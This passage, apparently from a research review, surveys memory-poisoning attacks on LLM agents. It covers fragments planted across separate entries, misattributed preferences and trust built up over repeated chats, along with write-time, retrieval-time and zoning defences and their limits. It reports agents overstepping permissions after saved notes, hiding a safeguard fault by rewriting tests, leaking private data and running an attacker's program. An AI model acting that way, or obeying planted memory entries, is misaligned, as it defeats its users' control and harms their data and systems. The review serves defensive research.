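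The researchers then removed one fragment from attacks that had worked. Depending on the model and environment, between 0% and 29.3% of these attacks still succeeded. None succeeded when both fragments were removed and only the cue was left. An attack doesn't always need every piece, because one fragment sometimes contains enough for the model to fill in the rest, so the simple multiplication above slightly underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

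When the fragments arrived in separate tool results, the average success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. This version repeated each fragment three times and added an opening passage that encouraged the agent to remember related information. Success rates varied widely between models. Ministral-3-14B, a small open-weight model, carried out the attack in 96.3% of cases with the longer filler, whereas GPT-5.6-Luna never did. Even with both fragments in one document, GPT-5.6-Luna's rate was no higher than 14.8%.

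It's unclear what this resistance implies for memory poisoning. Lee and colleagues' cue is an instruction that a cautious model might reject. In the certificate example, the user's question prompts the model to combine the entries, so there is no such cue. The resulting conclusion is also far less alarming than leaking a report, and several models that refuse obvious theft have followed planted preferences.

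### Designing entries as a set

*MemCollusion* (August 2026), also known as the Salami Attack, is closer to the certificate example because the agent meets the fragments in separate sessions. The attack divides the attacker's aim into pieces that each look harmless. An agent reads them as posts on MoltLab, a simulated social platform, and may save them as memories. In 48 test scenarios on OpenClaw, under the setting that most strongly favoured saving memories, the agent saved 81.3% of the memories and the attack succeeded in 75.0% of cases.

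If both percentages count scenarios, they correspond to 39 and 36 of the 48. Most of the failed attacks would then have failed at storage, and the agent would nearly always have reached the attacker's conclusion once it had the pieces. An assistant that saved entries less readily could therefore be much safer, so the 75.0% is best read as a result for an agent that saves them readily.

*MemIncept*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the idea to attackers who can only send queries to an agent. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, had already shown that such an attacker can plant malicious records without direct access to memory. The attack works if the agent saves the attacker's queries in a store that it also searches when handling other people's requests. MemIncept plants a set of ordinary-looking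 queries designed by an automatic search to work together.

The search works forward from the queries to check that together they lead the agent to the attacker's chosen outcome. It also works backward from the victim's likely requests, keeping the queries close to them in meaning so that the agent will retrieve the resulting records at the right time. These two parts match the last two conditions for success. They also conflict, since text that closely resembles a victim's innocent request has less room for anything that would change the agent's decision.

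According to its abstract, MemIncept clearly outperformed single-record attacks and came close to the success of explicit attacks, while automated filters had difficulty flagging it. Earlier attackers faced a dilemma, according to the abstract, because records strong enough to work looked malicious and harmless-looking records had little effect. This helps explain why an attacker would accept the losses that come with needing several entries. If a filter stops the complete instruction, a coordinated set can do better than the realistic alternative, a single mild entry that may not change anything.

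### True statements about someone else

An attacker may not need to write anything false. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) exploited a mistake that memory systems make about whose preference they are recording. They call this a role grounding attack, where grounding means working out which person a word such as "user" refers to.

Suppose an agent publishes a post on a social platform for AI agents, quoting a conversation in which its owner, labelled "user", expresses a preference for a weather service called SkyCast. The statement is true, and the post correctly identifies its publisher. Another person's agent reads the post and saves the useful parts. Its memory system keeps "the user prefers SkyCast" but loses the fact that this was somebody else's user. From then on, the second agent treats SkyCast as its own user's choice.

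Bu and colleagues tested five memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, with six models on a simulated platform. Each agent read posts containing the attack and then handled 500 requests. Without an attack, it would have picked each tool about equally often. After the attack, it chose the attacker's tool 92.37% of the time on average. That figure is high partly because agents change tools easily when they have no real preference. In the same set-up, exaggerated advertising for the attacker's tool, with disparagement of its rivals, led agents to choose it 74.04% of the time.

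In a closer look at three of the systems, Mem0 recorded the preference as its own user's in 78.1% of the entries containing it, A-MEM in 75.7% and Hindsight in 99.0%, even though the platform had attached the publisher's identity to every post. When Bu and colleagues asked the systems to label each entry as belonging to their owner or to someone else, Mem0 mislabeled 92.4% of entries and the other two mislabeled all of them. The error was evidently in how the systems interpreted the post, because merely failing to record the source would have left the labels correct.

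Entries that attributed the preference to its correct owner had little effect. On A-MEM and Hindsight, agents chose the attacker's tool about 9% of the time after retrieving such an entry, compared with more than 92% when the entry attributed it to their own user. The misattribution also depended on the post quoting a conversation. When the post stated the same preference without a quotation, Mem0 attributed it correctly in 95.2% of entries.

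Bu and colleagues extended the attack to steal private information by combining several harmless pieces. The agent stores two preferences from the quoted conversation, one for the attacker's tool and another for more accurate results. Neither mentions private data. The tool's description then states that supplying a personal detail, such as a phone number, will make the results more accurate. An agent with only the first preference would use the tool but have little reason to hand over the detail, while one with only the second might never open the tool. When the agent has both and reads the description, handing over the phone number appears to serve its user.

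This version succeeded 69.57% of the time on average, so the extra requirements reduced the attacker's successes by about a quarter. The drop was much larger for some models. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the attacker's tool in 68.0% to 96.8% of requests, depending on the memory system, but leaked the information in only 18.2% to 50.0%. Advertising was a poor substitute in this version, succeeding 8.25% of the time on average. The attacker could also reuse the stored preferences to collect email addresses, identity numbers or access keys instead of phone numbers by editing the tool's description, without changing the agent's memory again.

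GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a security checker, classified the role grounding posts as harmless in all five subject areas, but it flagged every post that used the attack developed by Pulipaka and colleagues. That attack passes off its text as coming from the user or another trusted source. A role grounding post contains no such disguise, because the error enters only when the victim's memory system rewrites the post.

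### Long delays and real memories

None of these results shows how well a split attack would work on someone who has used an assistant for a year. The assistant may rewrite, merge or delete an entry between the first fragment and the last, or between the last fragment and the request that brings them together. Yang and colleagues tested histories of up to 60 sessions, but with a single planted passage. In MemMorph, the memory grew more than sixfold after the attack, but any one of the three records could still work alone. An attack that needs every entry would presumably fail sooner, because losing any one of them would break it.

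Ma and colleagues split their rule in two, and Bu and colleagues planted two preferences. Their results also can't show how quickly success falls as an attacker divides the aim into more pieces, even though finer division would make each piece look more innocent.

The test memories were also unusually favourable to the attack. Bu and colleagues deliberately made the candidate tools equally attractive, and their agents had no long record of a real person's habits. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly argues that Dong and colleagues tested largely under idealised conditions when they achieved success rates above 95% for planting records and, on most datasets, above 70% for the complete attack.

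A real user's existing memory could hinder or help the attack. The finance manager's assistant has probably processed invoices and letters from her actual auditor. If the planted entry names a different firm, the model may flag the conflict or ignore the new name. But if the attacker knows or guesses the right name, the existing memory supplies one of the three entries, and the attacker needs to plant only two. In the illustration above, that would raise the chance of success from 0.41 to about 0.45.

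## Can repeated interactions slowly change what an assistant treats as allowed?

An assistant's behaviour can also change gradually as stored entries accumulate, even if they contain no hidden instruction to piece together. This drift can happen with or without an attacker. Each entry changes the assistant a little by itself, so removing one may leave most of the change in place, whereas removing one entry in the certificate example would break the argument.

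Suppose the finance manager's assistant asks her before paying any invoice. She tells it to stop asking about the small ones, and it records that she dislikes being asked about invoices. A month later it pays a larger invoice without asking. She doesn't object, so it records that she was happy with how it handled the payment. Then it pays a supplier she has never used before, even though she never gave it permission to do that and no attacker was involved.

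### Routine conversations without an attacker

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (May 2026), Xu, Du and colleagues tested whether ordinary use could weaken an assistant's safeguards. They used a language model to help write 70 conversations in English and Chinese, each with 24 user messages about everyday work such as scheduling. They ran OpenClaw through every conversation three times with each of four models, then examined what it had added to its memory files.

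The study measured three effects. In authorization drift, the files weaken the requirement that the agent ask before acting. In tool-use escalation, they widen the agent's choice of tools or include instructions to keep trying after a failure. In unchecked autonomy, they let the agent guess what the user wants, fill in missing details or extend a task without checking.

A program compared the added lines with a set of rules and gave each changed file a severity from 0 to 3 for each effect. The Harm Score for a conversation is the sum, over all changed files, of

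w × (A + T + U) / 3,

where A, T and U are the three severities and w is a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's influence on later behaviour. OpenClaw's main memory file has a weight of 3, so it can contribute at most 9 points.

For comparison, the researchers made four more versions of each conversation by planting one instruction, disguised for example as a tool's output or a note from the web. They also tested a remedy, StateGuard, described below.

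| Model | Routine conversations | Highest-scoring injected version | All versions, with StateGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 0.05 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 | 0.03 |

The routine conversations scored nearly as high as the injected ones. But each injected conversation also contained the whole routine one, so the small gaps show that a planted instruction adds little to a conversation that already causes drift. They don't show that ordinary chat causes as much drift as an injection alone.

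The conversations were also not entirely routine, because the prompt for drafting them allowed messages to build towards drift. In one that scored 9 with MiniMax M2.7, the user starts by asking for help with a team meeting, and in the second message tells the agent to do small actions without asking. Later, the user tells it to act first and accept corrections afterwards, fill in missing expense details from past habits, and carry this behaviour into similar tasks. The agent added 69 lines to its main memory file, and the user had asked outright for most of the change. When Xu and colleagues instead expanded 50 real chatbot conversations to the same length, the scores were lower, though all four models still saved some risky changes.

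The Harm Score rates the text in memory, not the agent's later behavior. Seven people reviewed 40 of the changes. The score flagged 86.7% of those that most reviewers considered risky, but it also often flagged changes that they considered minor. Each test was a single conversation, after which the researchers reset the memory, so the study can't show how drift develops over months.

After the agent replies, StateGuard has other language models review each change to the memory files and undoes any they consider dangerous. The version in the table uses a majority vote of three models, which cost less than half a cent per run. It missed only 4% to 5% of risky changes, but it also undid 49% to 61% of harmless ones. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of undoing them automatically. At those rates, the user would have to review about half of the harmless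 changes.

### From a saved permission to an unsafe action

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) did test later behaviour. In the study, agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, where the agent could find a reason to check with the user before acting. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions.

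Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in less than 1% of runs without the note, but with it the rate rose to 79% for everyday tasks and 81% for coding tasks. The effect was much weaker in some newer models. On the everyday tasks, unsafe actions rose from 1.3% to 16.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and to 4.8% for Claude Fable 5. These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task to fall outside what the user had allowed.

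Part of the problem was that the agents wrote notes that were too broad. A judge model rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, and a remark about one clean-up often became a general rule against asking. But notes that seemed fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. So even if a user approved a carefully worded note, the agent could still apply it too widely.

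Liang and colleagues also varied the number of earlier sessions. In this experiment, agents repeatedly updated software tests that were out of date and kept their own notes on the work. They then faced a correct test that had caught a fault in a safeguard. The right response was to report the fault, but an agent could hide it by changing the test.

Without memory, Claude Opus 4.7 hid the fault in 12.0% of runs. The rate was 10.5% after one earlier session and 69.8% after five. Sonnet 4.6 changed sooner, from 11.0% without memory to 52.0% after one session and 99.3% after fifteen. Opus 4.8's rate fell from 41.2% after ten sessions to 17.8% after fifteen, so more sessions didn't always raise the rate. Each figure comes from only six sequences of sessions, so some of this variation may be chance.

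Other research suggests that drift can be sudden and that agents may not recover from it. In one test from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that learned only from harmless tasks. The agents soon became more likely to carry out unsafe requests, and none returned to its original level of safety.

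### A passing remark becomes a lasting trait

Drift can also change what an assistant treats as acceptable to leave out. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, November 2026), a simulated user asked for help with an ordinary task, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. In passing, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The assistant then wrote notes for future sessions.

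Three of the five models recorded the remark every time, GPT-6 Luna recorded it in 99% of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 recorded it in 78%. Luna's note turned the remark into a general description of the user and added advice to use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming.

Cahyono then asked the assistants about 100 unrelated decisions where an incomplete answer could harm the user. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer must warn about carbon monoxide. With the self-written notes in memory, four of the five models left out critical information 5 to 14 percentage points more often than with neutral memory. Most of this difference may have come from having had any earlier chat, because only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase in omissions, of 8 points, compared with the same chat without the remark.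 The study is therefore strong evidence that a remark becomes a stored trait, but weaker evidence that the trait then causes harm.

An explicit preference had a larger effect. When memory included a user preference for short, simple answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out critical information in 64% of answers, up from 16%. The rate for Haiku 5.5 rose from 4% to 14%. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

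Cahyono also planted a similar preference through a web page that the user had asked the assistant to summarise. Gemini and DeepSeek saved it every time, and then left out critical information in 93% and 84% of answers, respectively. Luna and Haiku showed no such effect. Unlike the genuine preference, the planted one also rejected warnings, but a user skimming a list of memories could easily mistake it for something they had said.

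### Building trust on purpose

An attacker can cause drift deliberately by behaving like a trustworthy user for a while. In February 2026, Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, reported a laboratory test in which a Discord chat member without administrator rights tried to get OpenClaw to run a program. OpenClaw had full control of the test computer. Direct requests failed, so the testers staged a series of conversations, after which OpenClaw's main memory file described the member as someone to trust. When the member then presented the program as a system update, OpenClaw ran it, which gave the testers remote access to the computer.

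The test shows that such an attack is possible, but not how likely it is to succeed. Lakera used one small model and did not report how many conversations the attack needed or how often it worked. Lakera also designed the final request to resemble things the agent had already approved. If the earlier requests were worded differently, the new wording may account for some of the success.

Repeated persuasion has also changed an agent's behaviour outside a security test. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away goods until the business went broke. The paper also reviews 695 publicly reported AI failures, classifying 56 as behavioural drift and another 44 as cases where authority granted for one purpose spread to others. Some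 of these cases involved no long-term memory, and we can't tell from public reports how common drift is.

Attackers can also exploit an agent that copies what worked before. *MemoryGraft*, from December 2025, targeted a data-analysis agent that stores each successful task and retrieves similar ones as examples. The attack adds false records of success, which might describe a quick way to validate a file that actually skips the checks and marks the file as valid. Once the agent copies such a method, the false records could multiply, as planted entries did in tests by Yang and colleagues.

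In the experiment, 10 of the 110 stored records were malicious. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them were malicious. The search matched records by both wording and meaning, which helped the attack because a record needed to score well on only one. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have copied the bad methods. The attack also relied on the agent running code it found in a document, which a more cautious agent would refuse to do.

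### Why investigators blame the model

A single document can change what agents treat as an organisation's rules. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that share a document store and write business or medical reports. An attacker uploads one document that looks like a compliance policy and calls for reports to include information that the real rules forbid, such as customer identification numbers. The store keeps no record of who supplied the document. In later sessions, the agents retrieve it alongside genuine policies and treat it as equally authoritative.

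The researchers followed the 14 most effective documents through 20 sessions on four small open-weight models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without the forbidden information had fallen to 19.3% of its starting level, and it was the same in the twentieth. They call this drift, but much of it wasn't gradual, because in 57.1% of cases the agents adopted the false rule immediately. The first check after the start was at session five, so the full effect may have occurred sooner. In the comparison runs without a planted document, safety improved slightly as memory grew, so accumulation doesn't always make an agent less safe.

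Ahad and colleagues argue that an investigator can't tell from the logs whether a forbidden output was caused by the document in the memory store or by bad training, because a badly trained model with a clean memory could have produced exactly the same logs. The logs show no security alert and a set of policies that all look legitimate, so a fault in the model seems the natural explanation. If the organisation retrains the model but leaves the document in the store, the violations can return.

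The researchers tried three automatic methods for finding the cause of 64 such failures. The first attributed every failure to the model, the second attributed half to the model and half to memory, and the third was inconclusive for all 64. The paper's abstract mentions only the first result, which makes the problem look more uniform than it was.

Investigators can find better evidence by looking beyond the model. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. Ahad and colleagues also reran failed tasks with one document removed at a time to see which removal stopped the violation. This method identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where they could reproduce the failure, and it flagged no documents in 14 harmless cases.

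### Telling deliberate drift from harmless drift

Finding the memory entry that changed an assistant's behaviour doesn't show whether an attacker was behind it. If a user's careless remark and an attacker's message leave identical entries, the assistant will behave the same way afterwards, so testing its behaviour can't show which one was the source. Detectors such as *DriftGuard* (2026), which estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to drift, are therefore limited in what they can show about intent.

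Users may also learn little from an entry's wording. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, 93% of the notes written after a harmless request were broader than the request. Even if every attacker's note were too broad, finding such a note would multiply the odds of an attack by at most 1/0.93, or about 1.08. This applies only to users who have at some point told their assistant to stop asking. Someone who never gave that instruction would have more reason to be suspicious, if they remembered that they hadn't.

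A reliable record of where each memory entry came from would help against entries an attacker planted from outside, but less when the attacker stretches a permission the user really gave. In the finance manager's case, the record would correctly trace the first entry to her remark about small invoices. An attacker could then send a few more invoices, each slightly larger than the last one the assistant had paid. The assistant's notes about those payments would look like a record of her own habits.

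## Why do checks on single entries miss attacks spread over several, and what does better?

A write-time check automatically accepts or rejects a memory entry before the assistant stores it. It can compare a new entry with existing memory, but not with later entries or with the request that will eventually lead the assistant to combine them. To stop the attack in the certificate example, the check would have to reject at least one of three ordinary statements about an auditor and its requirements, and their wording gives no reason to reject any of them.

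### How a consistency check scores an entry

Gao and colleagues built a check that is simple enough to work through by hand. It compares a new entry with each trusted entry already in memory and computes a risk score,

r = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u,

where a is the overlap in wording, s marks a conflict in details such as a web or email address, and u marks words that announce a change, such as "replace" or "switch". Each runs from 0 to 1. The check keeps the highest score across all trusted entries and rejects the new entry if that score is above 0.58.

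Suppose memory contains the address of the company's payroll portal, and a new entry says the company has switched to a different address. If the overlap is 0.6, the score is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the check rejects the entry. The three certificate entries contain no conflicting address and no word announcing a change, so s and u are both 0. Even if every word overlapped with a trusted entry, each score could not exceed 0.45. The check would accept all three entries in any order, however much of the memory it could read.

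### Results from the MemPoison benchmark

Gao and colleagues released their benchmark, MemPoison, in July 2026. (A different 2026 paper, about an attack, has the same name.) The benchmark has 353 cases with a single openly harmful entry, 253 compositional cases and 621 dormant ones. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and several small open-weight models, with three memory designs. One design stores whole passages, another splits them into separate facts, and the third stores both passages and their summaries.

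Each case starts with harmless background in memory. The attacker's entries then arrive through the user's input, a tool result or a message from another agent. For a later request, the system retrieves three entries and the model answers. The behavioural corruption rate is the share of these answers that match what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single entry | Compositional | Dormant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
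| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Write-time consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model that judges each write | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Source-reliability retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Mixed defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check cut the corruption rate by 89% for single-entry attacks, but by only 56% for compositional attacks and 64% for dormant ones. The reduction for compositional attacks was probably as large as it was because many of the fragments looked more suspicious than the certificate entries. In the researchers' own example, for instance, the attacker's address could conflict with one already in memory.

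A language model that judged each write did no better on compositional attacks, even though it also received a summary of existing memory. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might notice more. But even a perfect reasoner that read all three certificate entries would find only an ordinary business requirement, and it would have to know that the third entry is false to reject them.

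The mixed defence combines the consistency check and the filter for unusual entries with source-reliability retrieval, which gives less weight to entries from less trusted sources. It had the lowest corruption rate for all three kinds of attack, and there were enough cases to separate it clearly from the consistency check alone. With each family of similar cases weighted equally, the corruption rate for compositional attacks was 9.77% (95% confidence interval 6.87% to 13.10%) for the mixed defence and 22.68% (17.78% to 28.06%) for the consistency check.

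More capable models were not safer. Without a defence, GPT-5 had the highest compositional rate of the ten models, at 59.72%, while the small Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at 42.96%. This fits the idea that these attacks depend on the model's ability to reason from what it reads. However, none of the ten is current.

The rates are also presumably higher than an attacker's first attempts would achieve. Human reviewers found that many sets of fragments failed to produce the intended effect together, so the researchers rewrote those they could and discarded the rest, and the rates cover only the sets that remained. The scoring may raise the rates slightly too, because a program labels the answers by comparing words. When Gao and colleagues checked its labels against human ones, it had correctly labelled all 193 corrupted answers but had also labelled 63 mixed answers as corrupted.

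### The cost in wanted entries

The defences appear to reduce accuracy very little when there is no attack. The models answered 94.40% of tasks correctly with no defence, 93.71% with the consistency check and 93.77% with the mixed defence. But these tasks relied on background entries that the consistency check and the filter for unusual entries stored without examining, so the scores don't measure how often either would reject something new that the user wanted to keep.

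Gao and colleagues set the thresholds aiming to keep 85% of harmless entries in a separate calibration set, which means losing about one in seven. At that rate, an assistant that wrote 20 useful notes a month would lose three of them, and the user might not find out until the assistant failed to remember something.

The researchers also tested a control that rejects every new entry. This cut the corruption rate to 3.70%, lower than any defence in the table, but the models then answered only 2.20% of tasks that depended on new, legitimate information, so a low corruption rate alone does not show that a defence is useful.

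### The retrieval bottleneck

Gao and colleagues followed the planted entries through storage, retrieval and use to find out where attacks failed. Write-time defences blocked 40.19% of single-entry attacks before storage. In 38.59% of compositional cases, the defences admitted every fragment but the search didn't return the full set. When all the fragments reached the model together, they caused harm in 83.6% of cases.

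"Causing harm" here means that the answer moved away from the attacker's aim, even slightly, when the researchers removed the fragments and reran the request. A stricter count gives a similar result. With all the fragments in the model's input, 86.22% of answers matched what the attacker wanted, compared with 1.82% after the researchers removed them. Of the three conditions for success described earlier, retrieval is the weak point of a split attack, since the model usually draws the attacker's conclusion once it has all the fragments.

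This protection is largely an unintended effect of retrieving only three entries. When the researchers varied that number, increasing it helped compositional attacks the most, with the steepest rise starting at about two entries. An assistant that loads a whole memory file at the start of each session has no such limit. Where retrieval is limited, attackers can target it directly, as MemIncept's search does by keeping planted queries close to the victim's likely requests. Lin and colleagues describe another method, ShadowMerge, which targets memories stored as graphs. Ordinary-looking interactions add conflicting relations, and the system's merging step then places them close together, so a search is more likely to return them together.

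Attacks spread over several entries can succeed less often as memory fills up, depending on how the system searches. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5 with Mem0 after adding records from other benchmark cases. When the search matched entries by meaning alone, the success rate of these attacks fell from 38.03% with 50 records to 8.12% with 500, while the rate for single-entry attacks fell only from 20.82% to 11.78%. When the search also matched exact words, attacks spread over several entries still succeeded 40.72% of the time with 500 records. Developers may therefore reduce the risk by searching by meaning alone, which in these tests also gave more correct answers when there was no attack. However, the added records were not one person's history, and a real memory could contain more entries that help or hinder the attack.

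Source-reliability retrieval makes entries from less reliable sources harder to retrieve, without rejecting any. It multiplies each entry's relevance by a weight for its source: 1.0 for background entries, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. Suppose a planted fragment from a tool result has a relevance of 0.9 and a background entry has 0.5. After weighting, the fragment scores 0.36 and the background entry still scores 0.5, so the fragment may lose its place. A single planted entry needs only one of the three retrieval places, which is probably why this defence barely affected single-entry attacks. A compositional attack may need two or all three, so displacing one fragment can be enough to stop it.

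The weights suited the benchmark unusually well because all the harmless background had the highest weight and everything from the attacker had a lower one. In a real memory, useful details from emails and web pages would get lower weights along with the planted ones. An attacker could also get the higher weight given to user input, as the "Summarize with AI" links would. Gao and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to the defences.

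### Measuring whether entries work together

Knowing that a set of entries caused harm doesn't reveal whether the entries needed one another. Gao and colleagues measure this by removing entries from the model's input and answering the same request again. The effect of a removal is how far the answer's match with the attacker's aim falls. For two entries i and j, the interaction is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ,

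where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the effects of removing each entry alone and Δᵢⱼ is the effect of removing both.

Two toy cases show what the sign means. In each, the attack succeeds completely when both entries are present and fails completely when both are removed, so Δᵢⱼ = 1.

| Case | Remove i | Remove j | Remove both | Ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both entries needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 |
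| Either one sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

When the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it. When either entry is sufficient, the attack still works after one is removed, so a test that removes one entry at a time would wrongly mark both as harmless. If each entry independently contributed half the effect, Ω would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

In the benchmark's compositional cases, removing both fragments had an average effect of 0.478, and the average interaction was +0.176. The effects of removing each fragment alone therefore add up to 0.654, or about 0.327 each, roughly two thirds of the effect of removing both. If every attack had needed both fragments, the interaction would have been 0.478, so many of the sets probably depended less on having both fragments than the certificate example did. The average can also combine pairs whose fragments depend strongly on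 each other with pairs in which one fragment accounts for most of the effect.

The measure can miss attacks that plant redundant entries. If three entries are each sufficient for the attack, removing any one or two changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, just as it would if the entries were irrelevant. Detecting them requires removing all three together.

Testing each entry and each pair is also too slow for live requests. With ten retrieved entries, it takes 55 extra runs of the model. The researchers' analysis took about 11 days on four data-centre processors, while the whole benchmark took three, even though they already knew which entries were planted.

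### Storing claims without acting on them

Another approach is to let the assistant remember what it reads but limit what those memories can do. ZoneClaw, which Ma and colleagues built on top of OpenClaw, divides memory into a fixed policy written by the user, a trusted zone and a low-trust zone. It also divides the agent into four roles:

- The observer reads outside material and records claims in the low-trust zone, but can't act on them.
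- The gatekeeper decides which claims may move to the trusted zone, after comparing them with the policy and existing trusted memory.
- The planner breaks the user's request into steps.
- The executor carries out the steps, and like the planner sees only the policy and the trusted zone.

In principle, this works well against split attacks. The gatekeeper compares each fragment in the low-trust zone with material that the attacker couldn't have written, so the fragments can't make one another look credible.

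Ma and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the design, running 15 trials each of the split hidden-copy rule and the version with false evidence of approval. Both attacks had usually worked on ordinary OpenClaw. In all 30 trials, ZoneClaw kept the claims in the low-trust zone, stopped the attack and still completed the user's task.

Thirty trials are too few to rule out occasional successful attacks. If the true success rate were 9.5%, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row. For the 15 trials with fragments, the corresponding rate is 18%. All the trials used one scenario and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike the automated searches in other studies, the attacker did not rewrite the emails after each failure.

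A more basic doubt is which fragments the gatekeeper will stop. In a separate test, it promoted three harmless facts from outside emails, such as a travel code and a project name, in all 30 trials. It can't have required independent support for every fact, since these details were new. Ma and colleagues conclude that it judges claims by what they request. A note that the company's auditor is Brook & Co. contains no request, unlike the two hidden-copy fragments, which together requested a good deal. The gatekeeper might well promote the note, and the trusted zone would then contain support for the next certificate entry.

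Removing the comparison with trusted memory led the gatekeeper to promote the attacker's claims in 46 of 60 trials, up from none. The attack succeeded in only five of those trials, partly because the executor often refused to follow the promoted rule.

Against attackers who didn't adapt, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 to six across all four scenarios and four models. All six occurred with Qwen3.7-Plus, which sometimes accepted a false address for a software documentation site. Defences that judged individual writes were less consistent. With Sonnet 4.6, a monitor that reviewed each proposed memory write cut the hidden-copy attack's successes from 12 of 15 trials to six. It didn't help against a rule to copy updates to an extra chat channel, which succeeded 14 times with the monitor and 13 without. Unlike an outside email address, a channel with an ordinary name doesn't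 look suspicious by itself.

ZoneClaw's main drawback is that it is slower. In a test with Qwen3.7-Plus, the average run took 177 seconds instead of 78, because each role had to wait for the one before it. The price per run rose from about 1.9 to 3.2 US cents. On 30 office tasks with no attack, the average score fell from 50.6% to 47.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Dividing the work between roles caused some failures. In one case, the user had explicitly authorised a post, but the planner's message to the executor left out that authorisation, so the executor refused.

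### Checking entries at the moment of use

A defence that runs at retrieval can use the request, unlike a write-time check, and has far fewer combinations of entries to consider. A memory with 500 entries contains more than 20 million possible groups of three, whereas ten retrieved entries contain 120.

*DriftGuard* estimates at this point how much each retrieved entry would change the agent's behaviour. Its developers first produced training examples by replaying tasks. For each retrieved entry, a language model removed any suspected harmful instruction from the text, and the agent continued from the same point with the rewritten version. The developers recorded whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. They repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result.

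They then trained a smaller model to predict these four effects from the request, the steps so far and all the retrieved entries, without any replay. The system rewrites any entry whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Prediction and rewriting added 1.52 seconds per task, while replaying every alternative took about 20 times as long.

In tests with three known attacks and three sets of tasks, attack success rates fell from 19.72–77.41% to 3.25–6.23%. Agents also completed more of the users' tasks in every combination of attack and task set. The attacks included Pulipaka and colleagues' dormant entries and MemoryGraft's false records of success, but none relied on combining harmless-looking fragments.

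False alarms are a bigger problem than these figures suggest. On cases from MPBench with GPT-5.6 Luna, the detector found 55.17% of the entries that caused drift when allowed to flag 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 4% of retrieved entries caused drift. Of 1,000 retrieved entries, the detector would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96, so four in five alarms would be false. That would be intolerable if each alarm interrupted the user. It matters less if the system quietly rewrites the flagged entries, provided that the rewriting model correctly identifies and keeps their useful content.

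The developers acknowledge that replaying with one entry changed at a time misses interactions between entries. If an attack uses two entries and needs both, changing either one stops it, so the replays would correctly identify both. But if either entry is enough on its own, changing one has no effect, and the replays would miss both. An attacker who knew this could plant redundant entries, although the trained model might still flag them if their wording resembled other attacks.

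Harmless-looking fragments are another problem, even when the attack needs every one. The rewriting step removes harmful instructions and keeps ordinary facts, so it would leave a note naming the company's auditor unchanged, and the replay would show no difference. The developers also discarded comparisons in which the rewriting had failed to remove the suspected cause of harm, so *DriftGuard* may have had few examples from which to learn what a harmless-looking fragment can do.

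### Tracing and undoing changes

No defence stops every planted entry, so an assistant also needs a way to recover. Lin and colleagues set out five requirements for controlling long-term memory:

- **Write authorisation:** only permitted sources can change memory.
- **Visible provenance:** each entry has a record of where it came from.
- **Retrieval by permission:** a search returns only entries that the person or agent making the request may use.
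- **Rollback:** the system can restore an earlier state.
- **Verified forgetting:** tests confirm that deleted information is really gone.

This is a framework for designing and auditing systems, and the survey doesn't measure how much the five together would reduce attacks. Each would help in a different way with the certificate example. Provenance would show that the three entries came from outside documents instead of from the finance manager, but not that Firm A was behind all three. An investigator who didn't know that could even mistake the three separate sources for independent confirmation.

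Versioning, which keeps a history of changes, would help if the assistant had merged the entries. Someone reading a merged line about the Keystone certificate could check the earlier versions to see which statements it combined. That history is harder to keep when memory isn't text. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which stores memory as a grid of numbers and changes the grid with each update, so correcting one fact first requires evidence of which updates produced it.

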